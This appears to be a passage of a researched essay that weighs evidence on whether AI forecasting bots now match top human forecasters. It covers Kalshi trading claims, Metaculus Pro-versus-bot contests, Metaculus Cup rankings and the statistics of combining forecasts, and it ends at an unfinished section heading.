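Trading profits seem like stronger evidence because earning them requires betting real money. In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that one startup founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes both founders but says the stock market result could be luck.

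Luck would be an unlikely explanation for the Kalshi story if only one account had been trading. A trader who always buys at fair prices has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, whatever the strategy, because the account's expected value never rises above $35. But many people and programs trade on Kalshi, and the few who make a fortune are the ones who talk about it at conferences. The figures also come from the founders, and the article includes no account statements or count of similar systems that lost their money.

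A system can make a real profit without forecasting better than the market in general. It can ignore thousands of markets and bet only on the few where the price looks wrong, even if its forecasts across all markets would be worse than the prices. It could also profit by reacting to news a few seconds before other people, or by buying a contract on one site and selling it for more on another. An account that starts with $35 can also exploit tiny markets where larger traders wouldn't bother to correct the price, and those prices are about as weak a human baseline as a market can provide.

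## Metaculus Pro Forecasters against teams of bots

Since July 2024, Metaculus has run six comparisons in which ten of its Pros and a large field of bots forecast the same questions before anyone knew the answers. This design avoids leakage and the need to adjust for question difficulty, and the human baseline consists of selected forecasters rather than whoever happened to be trading. The Pros have outscored the bots every time, but in both 2026 seasons their lead was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

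### How Metaculus picks the teams

In spring 2026, Metaculus released 327 questions to the bots and also gave 100 of them to the Pros. It drew the 100 at random from each week's batch, apart from some scheduling constraints, and later dropped one for ambiguity. The remaining 99 included 63 yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions. A team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on numeric questions.

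Metaculus invites the Pros based on their past scores and written reasoning. The human team's result includes every Pro who takes part, even those who have a bad season. Metaculus keeps the Pros anonymous in its published rankings and doesn't say whether the same ten return each season, though its mid-2025 report describes them as having practiced together for some time.

Anyone can enter a bot, so Metaculus needs a rule for choosing the bot team. The spring field had 173 bots, including more than 60 run by Metaculus. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the Pros did not receive, using each bot's total peer score when the questions closed, and the top ten became the bot team. In its report on the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compares this to a "qualification tournament" and notes that the Pros also qualified through their results on other questions.

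Using separate questions to choose the bot team matters because, with 173 bots, some will do well on any set of 99 questions by luck. If Metaculus had chosen the ten bots with the best scores on the Pros' questions, that luck would have counted in the bots' favor in the match. The rule changed which bots made the spring team. Only six of the ten were among the ten best bots on the Pros' questions, and a bot called cassi, which came fourth among the bots on those questions, missed the team.

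The protection isn't perfect, since questions in the same season can be related. A bot that guessed right about the direction of oil prices might gain from it in both sets. Metaculus also knows the ten Pros from the start but can't name the bot team until the season is over, so anyone who wanted to rely on the ten best bots in January would have had to guess which ones they were.

### What differs between the sides

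In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

The difference in time probably matters less than it seems. A bot can run dozens of searches in 90 minutes, and Metaculus scores both sides on the forecasts that stand when the question closes, so a Pro who keeps checking has the same news as the bots. Discussion among the Pros probably matters more, because if one overlooks a detail in the rules or has an outdated figure, another can point it out before the question closes.

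Some of the bots' errors were basic. In late 2024, the leading bot put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when the true figure was about $3.6 trillion. It gave the company a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable, while the Pros gave it 72%. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124 points on the Pros from a forecast based on a wrong number. That question alone improved the bot's average for the season by more than a point.

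Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that human forecasters, including Pros, now work with language models, so the contest compares AI systems with skilled people who have AI help. The results therefore don't measure how well people forecast unaided, although when Metaculus asked the Pros in 2025 what had improved their forecasts, they said that learning to work as a team had helped more than AI tools.

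Bots have had an advantage on numeric questions because they submit forecasts through software and can give a distribution of any shape, whereas people have to draw theirs by clicking on a screen. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their bots' scores without making their forecasts better informed. When Metaculus finds such questions, it converts them to a format without this loophole.

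### The results by season

A negative score means that the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bots on the team | Head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 (two-sided) |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 (two-sided) |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 (two-sided) |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
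| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1* | 0.935 (two-sided) |

The interval marked with an asterisk is calculated from the p-value Wilson reports. The first five contests each used between 93 and 113 shared questions.

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. If the Pros gave 60% to something that happened, a bot team that scored −20 on that question gave it 49%. With a score of −1.25, the bot team would have given it 59%.

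The p-values are not all comparable. A two-sided test can detect a difference between the teams in either direction, while a one-sided test can detect only whether the Pros were better. When the Pros are ahead, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the report on the first contest, doesn't specify which test it used, but its p-value of 0.036 matches a two-sided test.

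In one season, the fourth quarter of 2024, the choice of test determined whether the Pros' lead was statistically significant. Metaculus used a two-sided test and reported that it was not. A one-sided test, like the one it emphasized two seasons later, would have given a p-value of about 0.04 and a significant win for the Pros. Switching between tests also exaggerates the change between the two 2026 seasons. A two-sided test would have given a spring p-value of about 0.49 instead of 0.247, closer to the summer's 0.935.

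The title of Metaculus's late 2024 report suggested that bots were closing the gap. A reader objected that a one-question contest could also fail to find a significant difference, but would show very little about who was better. Metaculus agreed that the title was "a bit dramatic". The bots' score then got worse for two seasons.

The same caution applies to the 2026 results, but they are much more informative. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the bots a score of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. That rules out a Pro lead close to the one in 2025, but it doesn't show that the bots have caught up or that they are still improving. Wilson reports that the change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

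In the spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The average scores were nearly equal, however, because many of the bots' wins were larger. A team can win most questions just by being more confident, but logarithmic scoring then penalizes it far more on the few it gets wrong.

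All of these questions also resolve within a few months. Good Judgment notes that this limits what the contest can show, a fair point whichever side is ahead. A near-tie on whether a company will go public by March doesn't reveal who would do better on a question about the next five years.

### Changes of method

*AI Forecasting in 2026* describes the method as essentially unchanged over the first four contests. The basic design stayed the same, but several details that could affect the scores changed.

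The bot team changed the most. In 2024, Metaculus tried teams of one to ten bots on the questions that the Pros had not received, and used whichever size did best. In the third quarter that was nine bots, although Metaculus later found an error in its calculation and said it should have been ten. In the fourth quarter it was a single bot, pgodzinai, whose developer had spent less than 40 hours on it. The score of −8.9 therefore compares the median of ten people with one bot. That bot also combined several forecasts, running two language models eight times in total, discarding the two most extreme answers and averaging the rest. Since early 2025 the team has always had ten bots, a rule that Wilson and Bash say Metaculus adopted before it knew the results.

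The time limits changed too. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) reports that questions in the first contest stayed open for 24 hours. By the second quarter of 2025, the bots had two hours and the Pros had two days. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus gave the Pros questions it considered a little harder and more uncertain than the rest. Later it sampled the Pros' questions at random.

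The 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and the bots did especially badly on multiple choice.

| Bot team's head-to-head score | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | −9.8 | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | −37.5 | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric questions | −8.7 | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The samples for the new question formats are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions in the spring, but these formats explain most of the apparent decline at the start of 2025. The bots scored −9.8 on yes-or-no questions, almost the same as their −8.9 in the previous quarter, but the new formats pulled the average down to −17.7.

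Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in fall 2025, and its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* describes how 39 of the developers built their entries. But Metaculus published no comparison with Pros for that season, even though its *FutureEval* (2026) says that Pros forecast some of the questions every season. The spring 2026 report treats the second quarter of 2025 as the previous contest and doesn't explain why fall is missing. Without a fall comparison, readers can't tell whether the bots caught up gradually or in a few months around the turn of the year.

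The gap in published results also affected the public argument. When Good Judgment cited the Pros' lead in July 2026, the newest published contest was a year old. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the much closer spring score on September 2.

### What closed the gap

The improvement from −20.03 to −1.25 is about four times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The mix of question types changed between the two contests, but this explains little of the improvement. If the bots had kept their 2025 scores on each type and faced the spring contest's mix, they would have averaged about −18.7.

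Easier questions could also shrink the gap. The confidence intervals suggest that the typical difference on a single question fell by a little over half, from about 42 points to 18. But the average gap fell by 94%, so the bots must have become more accurate relative to the Pros.

Better models are the obvious reason. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey about the spring contest all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. The software around the models also seems to matter more than it did. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news once and run a short prompt five times. The best of them came second of 96 in mid-2025, but only 18th of 173 in the spring. Much of this may be due to better research. In late 2024 the Pros and the top bot were both well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The Pros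 were ahead because they were better at telling which events would happen. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 26 points for the bot.

The Pros' skill may also have changed. During the first four contests, newer bots overtook older ones, and Metaculus' GPT-4o bot fell from fourth of 55 to 82nd of 96. Some of that decline may reflect the model's aging knowledge, but it suggests that the field was improving. The bots still fell further behind the Pros, and Metaculus thought the Pros had probably improved with practice. A live baseline stays up to date, but scores against it measure the gap between two groups whose skill can change.

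### Individual Pros and individual bots

The Pros have done better in individual rankings than in the team contest. In both 2025 contests, all ten Pros ranked above every bot. In spring 2026, nine of the ten did, and two bots finished narrowly ahead of the tenth. That summer, only four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

Nine of ten Pros beat every bot, yet the two teams were nearly level. The individual scores show that combining forecasts helped the bots more. In the spring, the Pros averaged 22.6 peer points each. Six members of the bot team appear in Metaculus' published top 20, and they averaged about 18, while the other four had lower totals. A typical Pro was therefore ahead of a typical member of the bot team by around five points or more, but the Pro team led by only 1.25.

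Taking the median of the ten Pros' forecasts added little, probably because each Pro could read the other nine before settling on a final number. The bots worked separately, so their median could cancel out more of their individual mistakes. Because the Pros could see each other's forecasts, a Pro's individual score isn't the score of a person working alone. The rankings show that members of an expert team beat separate bots, but not how ten isolated Pros would have done.

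The figure of nine out of ten also depends on how Metaculus ranks forecasters. It adds up each forecaster's scores, and a skipped question adds nothing. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, which only four Pros exceeded, but it came 15th, mostly because it answered just 71 of the 99 questions. Its average was very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35, and ranking by totals is a sensible way to keep a bot from winning on a few lucky questions.

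The team score hardly changed, although the fall from nine Pros to four suggests rapid progress by the bots. One reason to discount that fall is that the number of bots rose from 173 to 274, which made it more likely that some would do well by luck. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, and it is the better guide here.

### How many bots are on the team

The bots that nearly tied with the Pros were the ten best. In the summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The larger team lost by slightly more than the bots had in the first contest, two years earlier. The Pros and the questions were the same for both teams, so the choice of bots alone changed the score by almost 12 points.

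In the spring, Metaculus tested a range of team sizes. The top bot on its own scored −4.51 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four did best, but the differences among these sizes were too small to mean much. Beyond ten bots, the score got worse until the team reached about 50, then leveled off.

Large teams do badly because most bots are much weaker than the top ten, and a median gives every bot equal weight. Many of the bots are also near-duplicates. Eleven of Metaculus' own spring bots used the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, including one with no search. A median of every entrant therefore depends partly on which models Metaculus happened to run.

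The top ten bots are the fairer choice against the Pros, whom Metaculus also selected for their accuracy. A team of all the bots would be better matched with all the site's users. Metaculus varied only the bot team in this analysis and always compared it with all ten Pros, so the results don't show how much worse the human team would do if it were smaller or less selective.

The result is much less flattering for AI on Metaculus's running leaderboard of individual models, which are all given the same simple prompt. In May 2026, after the spring contest had closed, the best model there was about 16 peer points behind the Pros, and a straight-line projection had such models overtaking them around June 2027. Both this figure and the team's 1.25 were on Metaculus's website that month, but they aren't directly comparable because the leaderboard uses other questions and a different scoring method.

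## Rankings among self-selected entrants in the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus chooses the teams for its contests between Pros and bots, but any person or bot can enter the Metaculus Cup, its most popular tournament for humans. Bots have placed near the top since summer 2025, and people now cite those placings as evidence that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. Alexander bases his claim that AI equals or beats top humans partly on the Cup, and links to a September 2026 article in *The Economist* headlined "Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters". The headline is weaker than his claim. A bot that comes fourth has beaten everyone below it that season, possibly including some excellent forecasters, but it might not beat them again.

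### How the Cup ranks entrants

Metaculus runs three four-month Cups a year and opens about four new questions a week. Astral Codex Ten puts the total at about fifty per season, including who would win Nepal's elections and whether the US would attack Iran. Entry is free, and Metaculus invites beginners to "make quick predictions on topical questions" and learn how the site works. The prize pool is $5,000, some of it for good comments. According to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, bots can enter the Cup to be compared with people but can't win prizes.

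An entrant's rank depends on the sum of their peer scores:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here s is the entrant's peer score on a question, averaged over the time the question was due to be open, and w is the question's weight. The weight is normally 1, but Metaculus changes it for questions closely related to others. An entrant scores zero on any question they skip and for any time before their first forecast.

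Answering more questions therefore helps anyone who is better than the field. Someone who averages 10 points on all fifty questions gets 500 and finishes ahead of someone who averages 20 points on twenty of them and gets 400. Answering early also helps. On a question open for ten weeks, a forecaster who is 20 points better than the others throughout scores 20 by starting on the first day but only 10 by starting after five weeks.

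As in the contests with Pros, ranking entrants by their total scores keeps them from winning on a few lucky questions, but it also means that a high rank reflects participation as well as accuracy. In its spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus found that two bots would have placed in the top five by average score. They came 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions.

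### Where the bots placed

A bot from Mantic, a forecasting startup, came eighth in the summer 2025 Cup and fourth that fall. A related forecast by 15 users, shown on the page for Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), had put Mantic eighth again in the fall, with a range from fourth to twelfth. In spring 2026, a bot from another startup, Preseen, came third behind two humans.

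In July 2026, Metaculus users estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. By August 20, a bot called Laertes led and bots held five of the top ten places, as de Neufville reported shortly before the season ended.

| Place on August 20, 2026 | Entrant | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laertes | Bot | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | Human | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 588 |
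| 4 | cassi | Bot | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533 |

De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in bots looking good, but he calls these placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

Metaculus also enters its own simple bots in the Cup. In summer 2025, the season when Mantic came eighth, a Metaculus bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th. The same bot came 23rd in the fall, and one using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd the following spring.

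### Top 7% or bottom third

The Metaculus bot placed 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, which put it in the top 7%. But only 51 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also placed 37th among those 51, which put it in the bottom third. The same pattern held in the next two seasons.

| Season | Bot's rank | All entrants | Position among all | Active entrants | Position among active |
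|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | 551 | Top 7% | 51 | Top 73% |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd | 539 | Top 4% | 42 | Top 55% |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | 1,130 | Top 3% | 54 | Top 61% |

The bot has the same rank in both groups each time. If Metaculus counted the active group separately, this means that everyone who beat the bot was active, and that all 500 of the less active entrants in summer 2025 finished below it. They made up 97% of the entrants it beat. (If Metaculus just reused the overall rank, some of those above the bot may have been less active, and its position among active forecasters was a little better than the table shows.)

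Less active entrants finish low even when they forecast well. To match Laertes's 661 points in summer 2026, someone who answered five questions would need to average 132 points per question, which means giving each correct answer nearly four times the probability that other forecasters typically gave it. That is impossible on any question where the others gave the correct answer more than about 27%, because the required probability would be over 100%. People who make a few forecasts and leave usually end up with a total close to zero, regardless of skill.

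A percentile among all entrants therefore depends on how many casual users enter. Between fall 2025 and spring 2026, the number of entrants more than doubled, while the number of active forecasters grew by only twelve. Metaculus's bot fell from 23rd to 33rd and did slightly worse relative to the active forecasters, but it moved from the top 4% to the top 3% of all entrants.

Some very good forecasters enter the Metaculus Cup, and Astral Codex Ten calls it "the World Cup of forecasting". Unlike World Cup teams, though, its entrants don't have to qualify, and in each of these three seasons more than 90% of them skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

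The specialized bots still rank well against active forecasters. They placed eighth of 51 (top 16%), fourth of 42 (top 10%), and third of 54 (top 6%). The choice of comparison group affects the conclusion much less for these bots.

### Who the active forecasters are

The active group is a better baseline than the full list, but it doesn't represent ordinary people, or even ordinary Metaculus users. Its members kept answering questions for four months for a small chance at a share of $5,000. People who start badly have more reason to give up, so those who remain are probably better than those who left. A bot that ranks 37th among 51 such people could easily be better than most people who would seriously attempt the questions.

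The cutoff of three quarters of the questions is also arbitrary. If everyone who finished above the Metaculus bot was active, a lower cutoff would add only people who finished below the bot, and its percentile would improve. With a cutoff of half the questions, the bot might have looked average. A strong forecaster who answered 60% of the questions doesn't count as active. One who answered 80% does, but is still at a disadvantage against a bot that answered everything, because active forecasters are ranked by total score.

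Some of the active forecasters are probably bots. A bot can answer every question as soon as it opens, so bots are likely to be more common in this group than among all entrants. As more bots enter, a high rank among active forecasters will increasingly mean beating other bots.

The humans also have help, since Metaculus advises entrants to look at the community prediction. Metaculus hides it at the start of many tournament questions to discourage copying, but afterwards anyone can follow it. If the community prediction did as well in the Cup as its average on the main site, it would earn about 740 points over fifty questions, more than Laertes had on August 20. The comparison is rough because the Cup has a different field and some of its questions were still open. But it suggests that an entrant who promptly copied the crowd on every question could place very high, and the leaderboard doesn't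 show whether any human or bot did this.

### How much is luck

Fifty questions are too few to rank good forecasters reliably. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, which had 297 questions, the ten best bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, and most of their 95% confidence intervals extended four or five points in each direction. With fifty questions, the intervals would be about 2.4 times as wide, or around 11 points each way.

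On August 20, Laertes led the fifth-placed entrant by 128 points, or about 2.6 points per question over fifty questions. Scores in the Cup may vary less than those in the bot tournament, because each forecast's score is averaged over time and good forecasters tend to gain and lose on the same questions. But they would have to vary far less for the order of the top five to be good evidence of their relative skill. Laertes led second place by 40 points, about as much as one entrant gains on another by giving 90% instead of 60% to a single event that happens.

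The top ten also changes a good deal from one season to the next. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring results with the summer standings in July and found two humans (benshindel and MarcosO) and two bots (manticAI and Laertes) in both top tens. If each top ten were drawn at random from 54 forecasters, the number active in the spring, about two names would repeat on average, and four or more would repeat about 7% of the time. Some people also skip a season, which makes repeats less likely. The overlap suggests that skill matters, but it is small enough that a single top-ten finish is weak evidence of skill.

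Preseen's results also varied widely. The company placed third in the spring, but its bot Preseen-Chestnut placed 40th in July. Someone who followed only the most successful bot would have heard about Mantic in 2025, Preseen in the spring and Laertes in August, and might have missed Preseen-Chestnut's 40th place. As on ForecastBench, the best of many entries probably benefited from luck.

The spring result is compatible with the conclusion Astral Codex Ten draws from it, that humans and AI are "in a statistical dead heat", but it isn't much evidence for that conclusion. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that luck plays a large part in any forecasting contest, and a noisy ranking would often put a bot third whether it were slightly worse or slightly better than the best humans.

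### The case for taking the Cup seriously

Mantic's record is harder to put down to luck. Its bot came eighth and then fourth in 2025, was in the top ten again in spring 2026, and stood fifth in August. If all active forecasters were equally good, each would have roughly a one in five chance of making the top ten in a season, and the chance of doing so three times in a row would be less than 1%. This calculation excludes the bot's first season, because that result is what drew attention to it. Although the August position was not final, the bot is very probably better than a typical active forecaster in the Cup, which is a much higher standard than a typical entrant.

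The Cup also avoids several problems that affect other comparisons. Its questions are live, which rules out leakage. Its entrants compete for money and reputation, unlike the survey takers in ForecastBench's public sample. Because scores are averaged over time, entrants also have to keep their forecasts up to date for months. Good Judgment has criticized ForecastBench for leaving out this skill.

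Some of the human entrants are very good. Benshindel was in the top ten in the spring and second in August, when bots held four of the eight places behind him. Astral Codex Ten reports that a few top superforecasters no longer felt confident of beating the bots. But the strength of the human field depends on who chooses to enter each season. In Metaculus's controlled contest that same summer, Wilson found that Pros took the top four individual places.

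Bots may also owe some of their success to doing more research than people do. De Neufville says Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board for one Cup question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Few people would put that much work into one of fifty questions for a share of $5,000. The extra research is an advantage for anyone who wants accurate forecasts, but a human with the same information might have done just as well.

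Preseen's bot has also won Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, ahead of every human. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may have a special advantage in finance. Another possible reason is that Market Pulse requires entrants to update their forecasts continuously, which a program can do easily but a person with a job would find tedious.

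## How combining forecasts changes who wins

The Metaculus Cup ranks individual entrants, but most other comparisons set an AI system against a single forecast that researchers combined from many people's forecasts. The method of combining them can determine who wins, even if the individual forecasts stay the same.

Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, an AI system puts it at 0.72, and the event happens. The AI's Brier score is (0.72 − 1)² = 0.0784 (lower is better). The people score 0.1600, 0.0900 and 0.0025, for an average of 0.0842, so the AI beats their average score. It also beats their median forecast of 0.70, which scores 0.0900, but loses to their mean forecast of 0.75, which scores 0.0625. A researcher could truthfully report either that the AI beat the humans or that it lost to them.

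### Why the mean beats the average person

The mean's advantage over the average person is not an accident of these numbers. Let pᵢ be one person's forecast, p̄ the mean of all the forecasts, and o the outcome (1 or 0). Each person's error has two parts:

pᵢ − o = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − o)

Squaring both sides gives:

(pᵢ − o)² = (pᵢ − p̄)² + 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − o) + (p̄ − o)²

Now average this over everyone. The middle term disappears because deviations from a mean always add up to zero, which leaves:

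average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The average of the individual Brier scores therefore equals the Brier score of the mean forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. In the example, 0.0842 = 0.0625 + 0.0217. Since a variance can't be negative, the mean forecast never scores worse than people do on average, and it scores better whenever any two of them disagree. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 paper on neural networks.

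The mean can still lose to the best member, as it does here to the person who said 0.95. The identity also doesn't show that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* warns against that inference. A wild guess increases both the variance and the average individual error, so the mean forecast may get worse.

The median has no such guarantee, because deviations from a median usually don't add up to zero. In the example they are −0.10, 0 and +0.25, so the middle term stays, and the median scores worse than the average person. A median ignores how far away the outlying forecasts are, which helps when an outlier is a typing error but hurts accuracy when the outlier is right.

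The order also depends on the outcome:

| Forecast | Probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | – | 0.0842 | 0.5842 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| AI | 0.72 | 0.0784 | 0.5184 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Log-odds average | 0.80 | 0.0392 | 0.6433 |
| Extremized mean | 0.87 | 0.0168 | 0.7573 |

If the event doesn't happen, the AI beats the mean and loses to the median. Any rule that produces a higher probability scores better when the event happens, so only results over many questions can show which rule is better.

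### Averaging log-odds and weighting forecasts

Log-odds averaging converts each probability to log-odds, takes the mean, and converts back:

L = average of ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

combined forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

On this scale, the step from 95% to 99% is much larger than the step from 50% to 54%, so confident forecasts count for more. That is why the example gives 0.80 instead of 0.75.

Neyman and Roughgarden give a theoretical reason for using both kinds of average. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), they prove that each scoring rule in a broad class has a matching way of combining forecasts, which improves on the forecasters' average score by the same amount whatever the outcome. The matching method is the mean for the Brier score, where the improvement equals the variance of the forecasts, and log-odds averaging for the logarithmic score.

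Weighting lets some forecasts count for more than others. The formula is the same one that gives the market price in the standard model of traders, but the weights depend on a forecaster's track record or the forecast's age instead of on wealth. In one analysis of Good Judgment Project data, researchers multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day of its age, so a two-day-old forecast counted 36% as much as a new one.

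Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared several methods on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The table gives Brier scores.

| Method | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Log-odds average | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Log-odds average, extremized by a preset rule | 0.126 | 0.111 |

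The same people's forecasts scored from 0.138 to 0.111, depending on how they were combined. That range of 0.027 is slightly larger than the gap between superforecasters and the public in ForecastBench's 2024 study, although the questions were different. Most of the improvement came from recency weighting, which works partly by removing forecasts made outdated by later news. When everyone answers at about the same time, the first column is the better guide, and its range is only 0.012.

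The effect of weighting forecasters by track record is harder to isolate. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm gave forecasters different weights, discounted old forecasts and extremized the result, but they don't say how much each step contributed.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* used logistic regression to learn weights for 15 language models from 160 older questions. On 94 newer questions, the weighted forecast scored 0.241 (lower is better), against 0.313 for the models' mean and 0.343 for their median. The models had no access to news and were often confidently wrong, so answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, would have achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement over the mean. The learned weights also made the combined forecast better at distinguishing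 true statements from false ones, so they did more than move forecasts toward 50%.

### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a combined forecast p toward 0 or 1:

extremized forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This multiplies the log-odds by a. Values of a above 1 make the forecast more extreme, and values below 1 pull it toward 50%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why a combined forecast tends to be too cautious. One reason is that errors near the ends of the probability scale are lopsided. If the right answer is 99%, errors can raise a person's forecast by at most one point but lower it by far more, so the mean ends up too low. The median largely avoids this problem.

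The other reason combined forecasts can be too close to 50% applies to the median too. Forecasters know they are missing information, so they sensibly stay closer to 50% than their own evidence suggests. But they are missing different things, so if everyone says 60% for a different reason, somebody who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), illustrates this with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0% to 100% heads, all equally likely. An expert who sees it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. If two experts both say two thirds because they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be two thirds. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the combined forecast should be three quarters. The experts give the same forecasts in both cases,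 so someone combining them can't tell from the forecasts alone how much to extremize.

Forecasters who have talked to each other or seen the same market price share more of their evidence than strangers do, so their combined forecast should need less extremizing (pushing the average probability toward 0 or 1).

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a log-odds method with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The method beat several widely used ones. But fitting a parameter can make a method look better than it is if researchers choose the value after seeing the outcomes. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, avoid this problem by deriving an extremizing factor from theory. For large groups, the factor is about √3, or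 1.73, and it gives the best worst-case guarantee, provided that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the last. Sevilla used their rule for the extremized forecasts in the table above, but acknowledged that the proof concerns estimates of quantities, not probabilities.

Extremizing can also make forecasts worse. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) treats whether to make a combined forecast more or less extreme as a separate question. Extremizing would probably also have hurt the combined forecast of the 15 language models without news, since their log-odds average did worse than both their mean and their median.

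A newer study of geopolitical tournaments, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, helps explain why more elaborate methods can beat a simple average. It found that simple averaging works almost entirely by canceling noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduced bias and used more of the information spread among forecasters.

### How much the human side could have gained

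Baron and colleagues show how much extremizing can change a human baseline. For each question, they split the forecasters into two groups by self-rated expertise. They then found the value of the extremizing parameter a that gave each group its best score over 80 questions.

| Group and method | Score before extremizing | Score with the best a |
|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 0.187 | 0.148 |
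| More expert, median | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Before extremizing, which moves a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, the more expert group was ahead and the median beat the mean. Extremizing reversed both results. The less expert group's forecasts had been too cautious by a larger margin, so extremizing improved them more.

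The improvements range from 9% to 29%, but these are upper limits because the researchers fitted the extremizing parameter *a* to the same questions they scored. They also left out one question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and extremizing would have made it worse.

Sevilla's results suggest a more realistic figure. Replacing an equally weighted median with an extremized log-odds average improved the score by 6%, from 0.134 to 0.126. A similar improvement would have lowered the public's 2024 ForecastBench score from 0.121 to about 0.114, putting it ahead of the best model (0.122) rather than tied with it. But extremizing might not have helped, because people who spend 40 seconds on a question may be overconfident, and on market questions they had all seen the same crowd forecast.

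After the 2025 ForecastBench update by Bastani and colleagues, a reader asked how extremizing would change the public's and superforecasters' scores. Alur and colleagues partly answer this for the superforecasters. In their backtest, the AIA Forecaster led the superforecasters by 0.0034. It stayed ahead when the researchers extremized the superforecasters' forecasts by various factors, including the one that helped them most (1.72). Extremizing therefore improved the superforecasters' score by at most 0.0034, or 3%. Other changes, such as giving more weight to those with the best records, might have improved it more.

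### Recalibrating only one side

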